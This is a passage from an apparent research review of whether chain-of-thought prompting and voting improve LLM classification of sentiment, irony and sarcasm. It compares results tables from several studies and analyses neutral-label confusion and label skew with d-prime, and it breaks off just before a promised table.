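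The reasoning may hold more information. Ye and Durrett checked InstructGPT's explanations on questions about several paragraphs of text. In 80% of cases, either the explanation was true to the paragraphs and the answer was right, or the explanation contained a false statement and the answer was wrong. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes RASC, a method that builds on a similar idea. It trains a program to score the quality of each reasoning path, then uses the scores to stop sampling early and to weight the votes. The paper also reports modest gains from ranked voting, in which the model lists several answers in order of preference. With only two labels, a ranking adds nothing because the first choice determines the second.

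## Results on positive, negative and neutral sentiment

### Financial news with and without reasoning

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) is the most detailed test of chain-of-thought prompting on sentiment. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model with built-in reasoning, to classify all 4,845 sentences in Financial PhraseBank, a news dataset labelled by people with a background in finance. The models had to judge whether a headline was good or bad for the company's stock price in the short term. Four zero-shot prompts varied the output: the answer alone, short reasoning then the answer, long reasoning then the answer, or the answer then an explanation.

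Several annotators labelled each sentence, so the researchers could group the sentences by the share of annotators who chose the majority label. The table shows macro F1 for each group.

| Model and prompt | 50–65% agreed | 66–74% | 75–99% | All agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.561 | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o, long reasoning | 0.505 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.866 |
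| GPT-4o, label first | 0.560 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4.1, short reasoning | 0.504 | 0.591 | 0.635 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4.1, long reasoning | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.650 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4.1, label first | 0.537 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

Direct prompting scored highest for both models at every level of agreement. On the unanimous sentences, short reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.4 points and GPT-4.1's by 11.4. On the most disputed sentences, the drops were smaller, at 1.3 and 4.8 points. Vamvourellis and Mehta suggest that reasoning may be less harmful, or even modestly helpful, when a sentence is ambiguous. The smaller drops support the idea that reasoning is less harmful on ambiguous sentences, but it didn't improve either model's score on them.

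With the label-first prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 6 points lower than with direct prompting on the unanimous sentences, and GPT-4o scored 3 points lower, about the same as with long reasoning. The explanations could not have caused these losses, because the models wrote them after choosing the labels. Asking for an explanation, or some other difference in wording, apparently lowered scores more than half as much as short reasoning did.

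### Neutral sentences read as good or bad news

Most of the damage was to neutral sentences. The next table shows how GPT-4.1 labelled the whole dataset, as percentages of all sentences.

| True label | Prompt | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Direct | 24.1 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Positive | Short reasoning | 25.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Negative | Direct | 0.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
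| Negative | Short reasoning | 0.7 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | Direct | 14.4 | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| Neutral | Short reasoning | 21.1 | 7.8 | 30.4 |

Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 67.2%. The loss on neutral sentences was larger than this overall drop, and gains on other sentences partly offset it. Recall fell from 69% to 51% for neutral sentences but rose from 85% to 90% for positive ones. The model still rarely confused positive sentences with negative ones. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, of which 2.4 came from neutral sentences.

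The prompts probably contributed to this, since they had no neutral option. The model could answer "YES" for good news, "NO" for bad news or "UNKNOWN" if it was uncertain, and the study treats "UNKNOWN" as neutral. But a sentence can be clearly neutral. One sentence in the dataset says only that a property company acquires, owns and operates offices in four American cities. GPT-4o labelled it neutral when it answered directly. With long reasoning, it described the company as expanding, said investors would like this, and answered "positive".

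The annotators had different instructions from the model. Malo, Sinha and colleagues (2013), who introduced the dataset in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, told the annotators to use only the information in the sentence, to avoid speculation based on prior knowledge, and to treat anything irrelevant to an investor as neutral. Vamvourellis and Mehta did not include these rules in their prompts, and told the model to act as a financial expert with experience of recommending stocks.

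Another sentence reports that an airline's traffic rose by 3.2% and its capacity by 12.2%. The annotators unanimously labeled it positive, as did GPT-4o when it answered directly. With short reasoning, GPT-4o wrote that capacity was growing faster than demand, which could hurt profits, and answered "negative". The reasoning is economically sound, but the answer counts as an error because the task is to reproduce the annotators' labels.

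### Long answers and difficult sentences

Vamvourellis and Mehta also sorted the answers by length. With the long-reasoning prompt, GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.820 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest answers and 0.490 on the fifth with the longest. They interpret this as overthinking. It could also mean that the model writes more when a sentence is difficult.

The label-first prompt is a partial check because the model writes the explanation after the label, so the explanation's length cannot affect the label. GPT-4.1's score still fell, from 0.773 for the shortest outputs to 0.697 for the longest, so length partly reflects difficulty. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.704 to 0.754.

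Comparing short and long reasoning on the same sentences is a better test of whether length affects accuracy. On the unanimous sentences, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both scored more than 2 points higher when the prompt asked for long reasoning. On the most disputed sentences, long reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score by 3 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 4. These results don't support a general claim that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on this task.

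### Reviews with several opinions

Reasoning might be more useful when a text contains several opinions that the model has to combine. Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, tested this on the laptop and restaurant reviews from SemEval-2014. They selected longer reviews that mention at least two features and change sentiment at least twice. The chain-of-thought examples described the sentiment towards each feature and then gave an overall label. The models were Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, and each prompt contained one to 18 solved examples.

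With one example, reasoning raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma-2 2B, from 0.24 to 0.62 on laptop reviews that imply their sentiment. It made little difference to the larger models, which often scored above 0.95 without it. The benefit also shrank as the researchers added examples. On restaurant reviews with openly stated opinions, Gemma-2 27B gained 18 points from reasoning when given one example, but nothing when given 18 examples.

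However, these scores measure agreement with a weighted vote of the models' own predictions, not with human labels. The SemEval data labels each feature but not the whole review, so Zheng and colleagues used the vote to create the overall labels. Models with higher measured agreement got more weight, and the figures ranged from 0.01 for Gemma-2 2B to 0.73 for the 27B model. An accuracy of 0.95 for a large model therefore means that it matched 95% of a set of labels that its own predictions strongly influenced. If reasoning corrected an error that most of the models shared, it would lower the score. The rise from 0.24 to 0.62 shows that the smallest model's answers moved closer to those of the larger ones, which probably means they improved. The study can't show whether reasoning helps the larger models.

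The researchers also wrote 100 texts in which emotions change several times, and reported similar results on them. Even with chain-of-thought prompting, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.78 as the number of changes rose from two to three.

### A reported gain on four datasets

The strongest contrary result comes from *Cost-effective sentiment analysis with chain-of-thought* (Shen and Devaraj, 2026). Its prompt, CoT-Sent, tells the model to list the words that indicate sentiment, consider negation and contrast, check for sarcasm or implied opinions, and then give a label. Shen and Devaraj tested it on two English and two Chinese datasets with models from 2024, including GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen-2.5-72B. It beat zero-shot direct prompting by an average of 2.5 points. GPT-4-Turbo improved from 94.8% to 97.2% on SST-2, from 94.1% to 96.8% on IMDB, and from 76.5% to 79.8% on a three-label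 dataset of posts from the Chinese social network Weibo.

Both prompts used a vote over five samples, so the gain doesn't come from voting. But the baseline was a bare request for a label, with no solved examples and no advice about negation, contrast or sarcasm. As with the other sets of prescribed steps, the gain could come from the advice rather than the reasoning. Accuracy rose as the researchers added the steps one at a time, but each step added both advice and reasoning.

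The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. An accuracy of 97.2% on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 leaves about 51 errors, yet Shen and Devaraj analyse 200 errors that remained with CoT-Sent. They also report that the method corrected 30 of 200 errors made by the baseline, or 15%. At that rate, accuracy would rise from 94.8% to 95.6% at most, and reaching 97.2% would require correcting at least 46% of the errors. The analysed errors may have come from another part of SST-2, but Shen and Devaraj do not say so. They give the margin of error for the 97.2% as ±0.1 points, whereas ordinary sampling error for a test of this size is about ±0.8. The gains are consistent across datasets and worth replicating, but their size is uncertain.

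### Results from models current in late 2026

*Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, October 2026) compared direct prompting with zero-shot CoT on five current models. Two of its eight datasets cover sentiment. SST-5 has film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive, and the TweetEval sentiment set has 12,284 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The table gives macro F1 out of 100, along with the average number of tokens each model wrote across all eight datasets.

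| Model | Tokens, direct | Tokens, CoT | SST-5, direct | SST-5, CoT | TweetEval, direct | TweetEval, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 6 | 328 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 126 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 70.4 | 67.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini | 7 | 49 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 | 11 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 195 | 365 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 68.9 | 68.7 |

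All five models scored lower on TweetEval when prompted to reason, and three did on SST-5. Judging by the token counts, only three of the five models give a clear comparison between answering with and without reasoning. GPT-6 Luna wrote no more when the prompt asked for reasoning, so its gain of almost a point on SST-5 suggests how much scores can vary without added reasoning. Gemini already wrote nearly 200 tokens with the direct prompt, so its results compare some reasoning with more reasoning.

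The other three models wrote almost nothing with the direct prompt and much more with chain-of-thought prompting. All three scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting on both datasets, by 2.3 to 4.3 points of macro F1 on SST-5 and 1.3 to 2.6 on TweetEval. Their instructions were in Chinese although the texts were in English, which may have affected the quality of the reasoning. Still, the pattern from 2025 reappeared with newer models, other developers and non-financial text.

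### How far a high starting score explains the results

Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency can add little when direct prompting is already very accurate. A model that scores 94.8% on SST-2 can gain at most 5.2 points, and Guo and colleagues found that even self-consistency typically improved SST-2 results by only 1–2%. Small models now do well on clear financial sentences too. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026), Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model that can run on a laptop, labelled 92.1% of the unanimous PhraseBank sentences correctly with a direct prompt.

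A high starting score limits how much reasoning can help, but it doesn't explain why reasoning sometimes makes results worse. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), which compared models with and without built-in reasoning, found that reasoning often lowered performance, particularly when there were only two labels. Reasoning also didn't help on TweetEval, where scores of around 70 leave plenty of room for improvement. The disputed PhraseBank sentences leave less room than their low scores suggest, because up to half of the annotators rejected the label that counts as correct.

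### Whether the labels record quick impressions

Vamvourellis and Mehta propose that people judge sentiment quickly and intuitively, so a model that answers immediately is more likely to agree with them. The annotators' workload fits this explanation, since each had a month to label about 1,500 sentences on average. The large loss on unanimous sentences also fits, since first impressions should be clearest on these.

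But the annotators had a training phase and written guidelines, and the study that introduced the dataset does not report how long they spent on each sentence. They may equally well have been following the rule against speculation, as a slow and careful reader would. Adding this rule to a reasoning prompt would help separate the two explanations. If reasoning then stopped lowering accuracy, the missing rule would be the likely cause, but if the loss remained, quick impressions would be a more plausible explanation. None of the studies above included this test.

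### The boundary of neutral

An unclear boundary between neutral and the other labels explains more of the evidence. People also have trouble with it. When all 16 PhraseBank annotators labelled the same 150 sentences, they agreed 98.7% of the time on positive versus negative and 94.2% on negative versus neutral, but only 75.2% on positive versus neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute this to "company glitter", the optimistic tone firms routinely use to describe themselves. The most common error in Vamvourellis and Mehta's results also involves these two labels, with neutral sentences labelled as positive.

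Language models can misclassify neutral text even when they don't reason before answering. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, had six language models label Turkish shopping reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Qwen3 32B recognised only 31% of the neutral reviews, and Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70% of them positive. BERTurk, a much smaller model trained on labelled reviews from the same dataset, recognised 61% of them. Its overall accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 77.3% for Qwen3.

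When the researchers removed the neutral reviews, Qwen3's accuracy rose to 90.8%, slightly above BERTurk's 90.4%. Qwen3 could tell positive from negative reviews as well as the trained model, but it had not learned what these annotators meant by neutral. The researchers also removed common function words from the reviews, which may have made mixed opinions harder to recognise.

In the same study, long reasoning kept GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, from reaching a label on 148 of the 1,274 test reviews. Its reported accuracy of 79.0% covers only the reviews it labelled. Counting the failures as errors lowers its accuracy to 69.9%, the lowest of any model in the study.

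Studies of other subjects have also found that models often mislabel neutral text. In *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025), Llama correctly labelled 95% of tweets that supported HPV vaccination and 90% of those that promoted going without it, but only 39% of neutral ones. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini often labelled neutral tweets about science as positive.

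Neutral texts are hard to classify partly because "neutral" has several meanings. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) explains that a neutral text may contain no emotional cues, or its positive and negative points may cancel out. Weakly positive and weakly negative texts are hard to distinguish from both kinds. In PhraseBank, neutral mostly means that a sentence has no clear effect on the stock price. In the Turkish data, one review labelled neutral advises buying a larger size because the garment is narrow, and calls the quality average. Because that review expresses opinions, a prompt that defined neutral as "expresses no opinion" would lead a model to the wrong label.

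The F1 scores for each class can conceal that a model is labeling neutral sentences as positive. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.67 for positive PhraseBank sentences and 0.85 for neutral ones. Positive can look like the more difficult class even when the mislabeled sentences are neutral, because each neutral sentence labeled positive lowers the precision of the positive class. The same error affects the neutral F1 less because the neutral class is about twice as large. A table of true and assigned labels, like the one for GPT-4.1 above, shows which class the mislabeled sentences belong to.

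The boundary between neutral and the other labels may not explain every loss. Zhang and Yu don't report which labels changed on TweetEval, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning affected neutral tweets most. CoT-Sent gained on Weibo, which also has a neutral class, so having one doesn't always lead to a loss.

### Definitions and solved examples

If a model lacks a clear boundary for the neutral label, a definition or some examples should help more than general reasoning. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) reports an encouraging result, in which GPT-6 Luna classified 1,000 PhraseBank sentences with 96% accuracy. The test used an OpenAI service that returns a probability for each label without written reasoning. The prompt adopted the annotators' viewpoint, ruled out outside knowledge, and defined neutral as having no clear economic influence or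 a balance of opposing signals.

*NEPSEE* (2026) studied Nepali sentiment using a prompt that repeated the annotators' instructions. With three labels, three commercial models scored between 0.882 and 0.896, about the same as smaller models trained on the data.

Neither study tested the same prompt without the definition, and both used much newer models than the 2025 PhraseBank study. GPT-6 Luna may also have seen PhraseBank during training. A definition does not guarantee a good result, since the same model reached only 65% with a similar one on another set of financial headlines.

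Solved examples can show a model a boundary between labels that is hard to define. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the gain from reasoning disappeared as the number of examples grew, which suggests that the examples helped in much the same way. When the researchers reversed the sentiment labels in the examples, Gemma-2 27B's agreement with its original answers was 0.81 with four examples and 0.69 with 12. The model was therefore using the examples' labels as well as copying their format.

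Models tend to choose positive or negative, so Schmitt and colleagues put extra neutral examples into their few-shot prompts, which improved results beyond the neutral class as well. Examples help less on SST-2, which has no neutral label. In Sun and colleagues' tests, described earlier, adding 16 examples raised the accuracy of direct prompting by less than a point.

The most useful solved examples are probably texts near the boundary between labels. In one PhraseBank sentence, a company's net sales rose by 1%, helped by businesses it had bought. The annotators labeled it positive, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they answered directly. After reasoning that the growth was small and came from acquisitions, GPT-4o answered "neutral" with the long prompt and GPT-4.1 answered "negative" with the short one. A solved example of this kind would show the model that a small rise still counts as positive,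 which it could not infer from the sentence alone.

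## Results on irony and sarcasm

Two 2026 studies tested GPT-4o-mini on tweets from the same irony dataset and got opposite results when they compared a vote over several chains of thought with a single chain. The vote scored 10 points lower in Schmitt and colleagues' study and 5 points higher in Guo and colleagues' study. Both studies also report very large gains from reasoning for other models.

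### Two models on four datasets

Schmitt and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both released in 2024, on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. They tried direct prompts with zero, one, and several solved examples. The chain-of-thought prompt contained one example with written reasoning, and the self-consistency vote used three runs of that prompt. The table shows weighted F1.

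| Dataset | Model | Direct | One example | Several examples | CoT | Zero-shot CoT | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Gemini | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SB10k (German tweets) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| SB10k (German tweets) | Gemini | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
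| SemEval-2014 aspects | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SemEval-2014 aspects | Gemini | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SemEval-2018 irony | GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| SemEval-2018 irony | Gemini | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o-mini performed best on every dataset when the prompt gave several examples and did not ask for reasoning. Zero-shot CoT lowered its performance most on the German tweets, where recall for neutral tweets fell from 0.52 to 0.28.

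Gemini's result on SST-2 is the study's best evidence that reasoning helps. Compared with direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting raised recall for positive reviews from 0.72 to 0.94, while recall for negative reviews fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. A prompt with one example and no reasoning raised F1 by less than half as much as chain-of-thought prompting did.

### More tweets labelled ironic

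On irony, the two models moved in opposite directions. Recall for each class shows what happened:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, ironic | GPT-4o-mini, not ironic | Gemini, ironic | Gemini, not ironic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| One example | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Several examples | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| CoT | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
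| Vote | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o-mini find slightly more of the ironic tweets and mislabel many more of the sincere ones. In one sincere tweet about a basketball trade, the writer praises a player's talent and calls it "kind of amazing" that Denver got him and a second player in exchange for one. GPT-4o-mini labelled the tweet correctly when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought prompting, it correctly wrote that the writer seemed to think Denver had done surprisingly well. But it then treated this surprise as irony, writing that the comment could be seen as ironic if the deal was better than expected, and answered "Yes".

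The wording of the irony prompts may encourage this. They ask whether a text contains "ironic or sarcastic elements", and a model can usually find something that might qualify.

With the direct prompt, Gemini, by contrast, labelled almost everything ironic, so any prompt that made it answer "not ironic" more often was likely to raise its score. This produced the 19-point gain discussed earlier, most of which doesn't seem to need reasoning. One ironic example without reasoning raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.57, and one with reasoning raised it to 0.60. Reasoning without an example raised it only to 0.44.

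### A voting loss that voting cannot explain

Voting did worse than one run of the same prompt, and Schmitt and colleagues describe the vote as converging on confident mistakes. Repeated errors could explain why voting fails to help, but not why it does worse, because if all three samples give the same wrong label, a single sample would have been wrong too.

By the limit given earlier, three votes can lower expected accuracy by at most (1 − *a*)/8, where *a* is the accuracy of single samples. The limit also holds for three labels if the user breaks ties at random, since a three-way tie can only add correct answers.

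| Dataset | Model | CoT accuracy | Vote accuracy | Change in points | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | −7 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | Gemini | 95% | 89% | −6 | 0.6 |
| Irony | GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 59% | −8 | 4.1 |
| Irony | Gemini | 63% | 55% | −8 | 4.6 |
| SB10k | GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 63% | +1 | 4.8 |
| SB10k | Gemini | 55% | 58% | +3 | 5.6 |
| Aspects | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 82% | −1 | 2.1 |
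| Aspects | Gemini | 83% | 83% | 0 | 2.1 |

All four results on two-label datasets break the limit, but none of the four on three-label datasets do. Chance is unlikely to explain losses of 60 to 80 texts out of 1,000, especially at a temperature of 0.2, where three runs will mostly agree. Something other than the vote probably changed between the runs.

One possible explanation is that the voting script left out the solved example on the two-label tasks. On the irony tweets, Gemini's recalls in the voting runs (0.96 and 0.13) are close to those for zero-shot CoT (0.97 and 0.11) and far from those for the chain-of-thought prompt that the voting runs were supposed to repeat (0.88 and 0.37). Gemini's results on SST-2 show the same pattern. On the three-label datasets, the voting results resemble those for the intended prompt.

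This explanation doesn't account for GPT-4o-mini's results on SST-2, where zero-shot CoT scored 0.92 and the vote 0.85. The label list might be responsible for the vote's lower score. The chain-of-thought prompt printed for sentiment offers three labels, including neutral, although SST-2 has only two. If the voting run used that prompt and the script counted "neutral" as negative, recall for positive reviews would fall while recall for negative ones stayed high. In the voting run, recall was 0.73 for positive reviews and 0.99 for negative ones. Both explanations are guesses. Comparing the prompts and label parsing in the code for the two conditions would help check them.

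The significance tests contain a smaller error. For GPT-4o-mini with several examples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on SST-2 is 0.067 to 0.120, but the reported gain is only 0.02. The German tweets have the same interval to four decimal places, and their reported gain of 0.09 falls within it. The SST-2 entry is almost certainly a copying mistake, so it doesn't show that the small gain on SST-2 is significant.

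### The opposite result from nine models

Guo and colleagues tested nine models between December 2025 and February 2026, using no solved examples in their main experiments. The table shows macro F1 out of 100 on the 784 irony test tweets. "Long CoT" lets the model write up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Vote | Long CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 65.9 | 71.2 | Not listed |
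| Gemma-3-4B | 40.4 | 60.1 | 53.7 | Not listed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 62.0 | 66.0 | Not listed |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 66.1 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 79.0 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 75.5 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the two studies report similar scores with a single chain of thought (0.66 and 65.9) but different scores with direct prompting (0.73 and 66.7). Reasoning therefore appears to lower the score by 7 points in one study and by less than 1 in the other. Differences between the prompts could explain this, since Guo and colleagues asked for one label from a list instead of asking about ironic elements. They also used a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.2 and a different selection of tweets.

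Voting scored 0.56 in the first study and 71.2 in the second. Temperature can explain part of this gap, because three samples at 0.2 vary little. But their vote should then score about the same as a single chain, and it scored 10 points lower. The studies also differ on SST-2, where voting lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.85 in Schmitt and colleagues' study but raised GPT-4o-mini's score slightly, from 93.3 to 93.8, in the second. The unexplained losses in the first study are therefore weak evidence against voting.

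The second study's evidence for voting also has gaps. The reported variation between voting runs is 0.00 on all five datasets for GPT-5.2 and on four of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models give nearly deterministic results under voting. But identical scores on so many datasets are hard to believe at a temperature of 0.9, and it seems more likely that each of these experiments ran only once.

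Among the five larger models, a single chain of thought clearly helped only DeepSeek-V3.2 on these tweets. It made no difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered the scores of the other three. Voting scored within 1.5 points of direct prompting for all five. Long CoT had larger effects, ranging from a gain of 8.5 points for Kimi-K2 to a loss of 3.5 for Qwen3-Max.

### Always answering "not sarcastic"

The same nine models also labelled iSarcasmEval. Its English test set has 200 sarcastic and 1,200 non-sarcastic texts (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022, *SemEval-2022 Task 6*), so a program that always answers "not sarcastic" is 85.7% accurate. Its F1 is 92.3 for the non-sarcastic class and 0 for the sarcastic class, which gives a macro F1 of 46.2.

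Guo and colleagues report results for 60 combinations of model and method on this dataset, and only two are more accurate than that program. Both use GPT-5.2, one with long CoT (86.5%) and the other with graph of thoughts (87.4%), which lets the model branch and merge lines of reasoning.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the program can score well by labeling every text as not sarcastic. Large gains in macro F1 can also mislead. Reasoning raised Gemma-3-4B's macro F1 substantially, but only to 47.3, barely above the program's score.

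### Separating skew from skill

When a model labels too many texts sarcastic, its F1 can rise because it gets better at telling sarcasm from sincerity, or simply because it has a higher threshold for answering "sarcastic". Signal detection theory offers a way to measure these two effects separately.

Suppose the model gives every text a sarcasm score and answers "sarcastic" whenever the score is above a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores of sarcastic and sincere texts follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the cut-off improves recall for sincere texts and lowers it for sarcastic ones, but it leaves the distance between the curves unchanged. That distance, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

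d′ = *z*(recall for sarcastic texts) + *z*(recall for sincere texts)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and 84% recall on both classes gives about 2.

For the recalls in Schmitt and colleagues' irony test, the formula gives Gemini a d′ of about 0.8 with both direct and chain-of-thought prompting. The direct figure is rough, because with recalls this extreme, rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1. Still, there is no sign that the 19-point gain came from better recognition of irony. GPT-4o-mini's d′ fell from 1.3 to 1.1 with reasoning, so it became somewhat worse at telling the classes apart, as well as more inclined to answer "ironic".

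Guo and colleagues report accuracy and macro F1 but not recall. For iSarcasmEval, recall can be calculated from these scores and the class sizes. For example, Gemma's accuracy of 28.55% with direct prompting means about 1,000 errors. Only 200 texts are sarcastic, so at least 800 of the errors must be sincere texts that Gemma labelled sarcastic. Macro F1 then determines how the errors divide between the classes. The recalls below come from this calculation, which assumes that every output contained a valid label. In tree of thoughts, the model explores several branches of reasoning and continues from the more promising ones.

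| Model | Method | Macro F1 | Recall, sarcastic | Recall, sincere | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Direct | 28.6 | 97–100% | 17% | At least 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CoT | 47.3 | 94% | 43% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct | 32.0 | 99% | 21% | About 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | CoT | 53.0 | 84% | 54% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Vote | 61.2 | 82% | 67% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tree of thoughts | 67.7 | 63% | 83% | 1.3 |
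| GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 51.7 | 96% | 49% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CoT | 52.0 | 96% | 49% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Vote | 57.5 | 92% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | 62.1 | 48% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoT | 52.2 | 96% | 50% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Direct | 53.7 | 89% | 54% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | CoT | 60.6 | 94% | 62% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Direct | 75.0 | 94% | 81% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | CoT | 75.3 | 95% | 81% | 2.5 |

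Qwen3-8B with tree of thoughts had the largest gain in the study. Guo and colleagues report that its macro F1 rose by 111.89%, but its d′ did not rise. With direct prompting the model labelled nearly everything sarcastic, and with tree of thoughts it missed more than a third of the sarcastic texts. Because sincere texts outnumber sarcastic ones by six to one, labelling fewer texts sarcastic raised macro F1 sharply despite those misses. GPT-4o-mini's gain of more than 5 points from voting looks like a milder case of the same effect.

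Skew can also hide an improvement, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning lowered the model's macro F1 by 10 points but raised its d′ from 0.9 to 1.7. With reasoning, it found almost twice as many sarcastic texts but also produced about 400 more false alarms. Someone flagging sarcasm for human review might well prefer the reasoning prompt despite its lower macro F1.

Skew accounts for the largest gains, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2's. Its recall rose for both classes, which a changed cut-off cannot cause. Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped this model, at least, to recognise sarcasm.

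If the cut-off is the problem, a user could move it with less computation by telling the model that most of the texts are sincere. A user could also use a direct prompt and label a text sarcastic only when the probability of "sarcastic" exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled texts. Neither study tried these alternatives.

GPT-4o-mini's recall for sarcastic texts fell nearly 4 points from 96% with voting, which is a little odd. Guo and colleagues' token totals suggest around five votes per text, and five votes could lower recall by only about 1 point. There may have been more votes than the totals suggest, or the voting runs may have differed in some other way, as they seem to have done in the first study.

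### The same skew in 2024

An earlier benchmark contains even clearer cases of chain-of-thought prompting lowering scores. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models on six sarcasm datasets, using direct prompts without solved examples, direct prompts with them, and chain-of-thought prompts with them. GPT-4 Turbo's average F1 was 68.4 with a direct prompt and two examples, and 64.7 with chain-of-thought prompting. Mistral-7B's average fell from 55.8 to 47.5.

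Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in steps doesn't suit sarcasm detection because people recognise sarcasm as a whole, not through step-by-step logic. They also suggest that ordinary chains of thought don't include a check for a contradiction between surface sentiment and true intention. The prescribed steps described earlier are meant to correct this.

The recall and precision figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that reasoning led the model to label more posts as sarcastic, both correctly and incorrectly. On one set of online debate posts, reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's recall for sarcasm from 86.2% to 93.0% and lowered its precision from 70.0% to 63.4%. According to the paper's error analysis, GPT-4 Turbo missed most of the sarcastic posts in this dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 86%.

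Llama 3 8B was much less stable. On a test portion of iSarcasmEval with 299 texts, it labelled practically every text sarcastic when given a direct prompt and no examples, so its recall for sarcasm was 100% but its accuracy was 13.4%. Two solved examples, one of each class, reduced recall to 7.9% and raised accuracy to 84.6%. With chain-of-thought prompting, recall was 44.7%, and 13.2% of the texts it labelled sarcastic were sarcastic. About 13% of all the texts were sarcastic, so these labels were no better than random.

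The benchmark reports F1 for the sarcastic class, which gives a misleading comparison of these three results. Labelling everything sarcastic scored 22.7, higher than using two examples (11.5) or reasoning (20.4). A reader who compared only the last two scores would conclude that reasoning had nearly doubled the model's ability to detect sarcasm.

### Solved examples together with reasoning

Skewed direct prompts make poor baselines for judging whether reasoning helps. Guo and colleagues tested whether it still helps after four solved examples have shown the model what the labels mean. The table shows macro F1 for the two models they tested.

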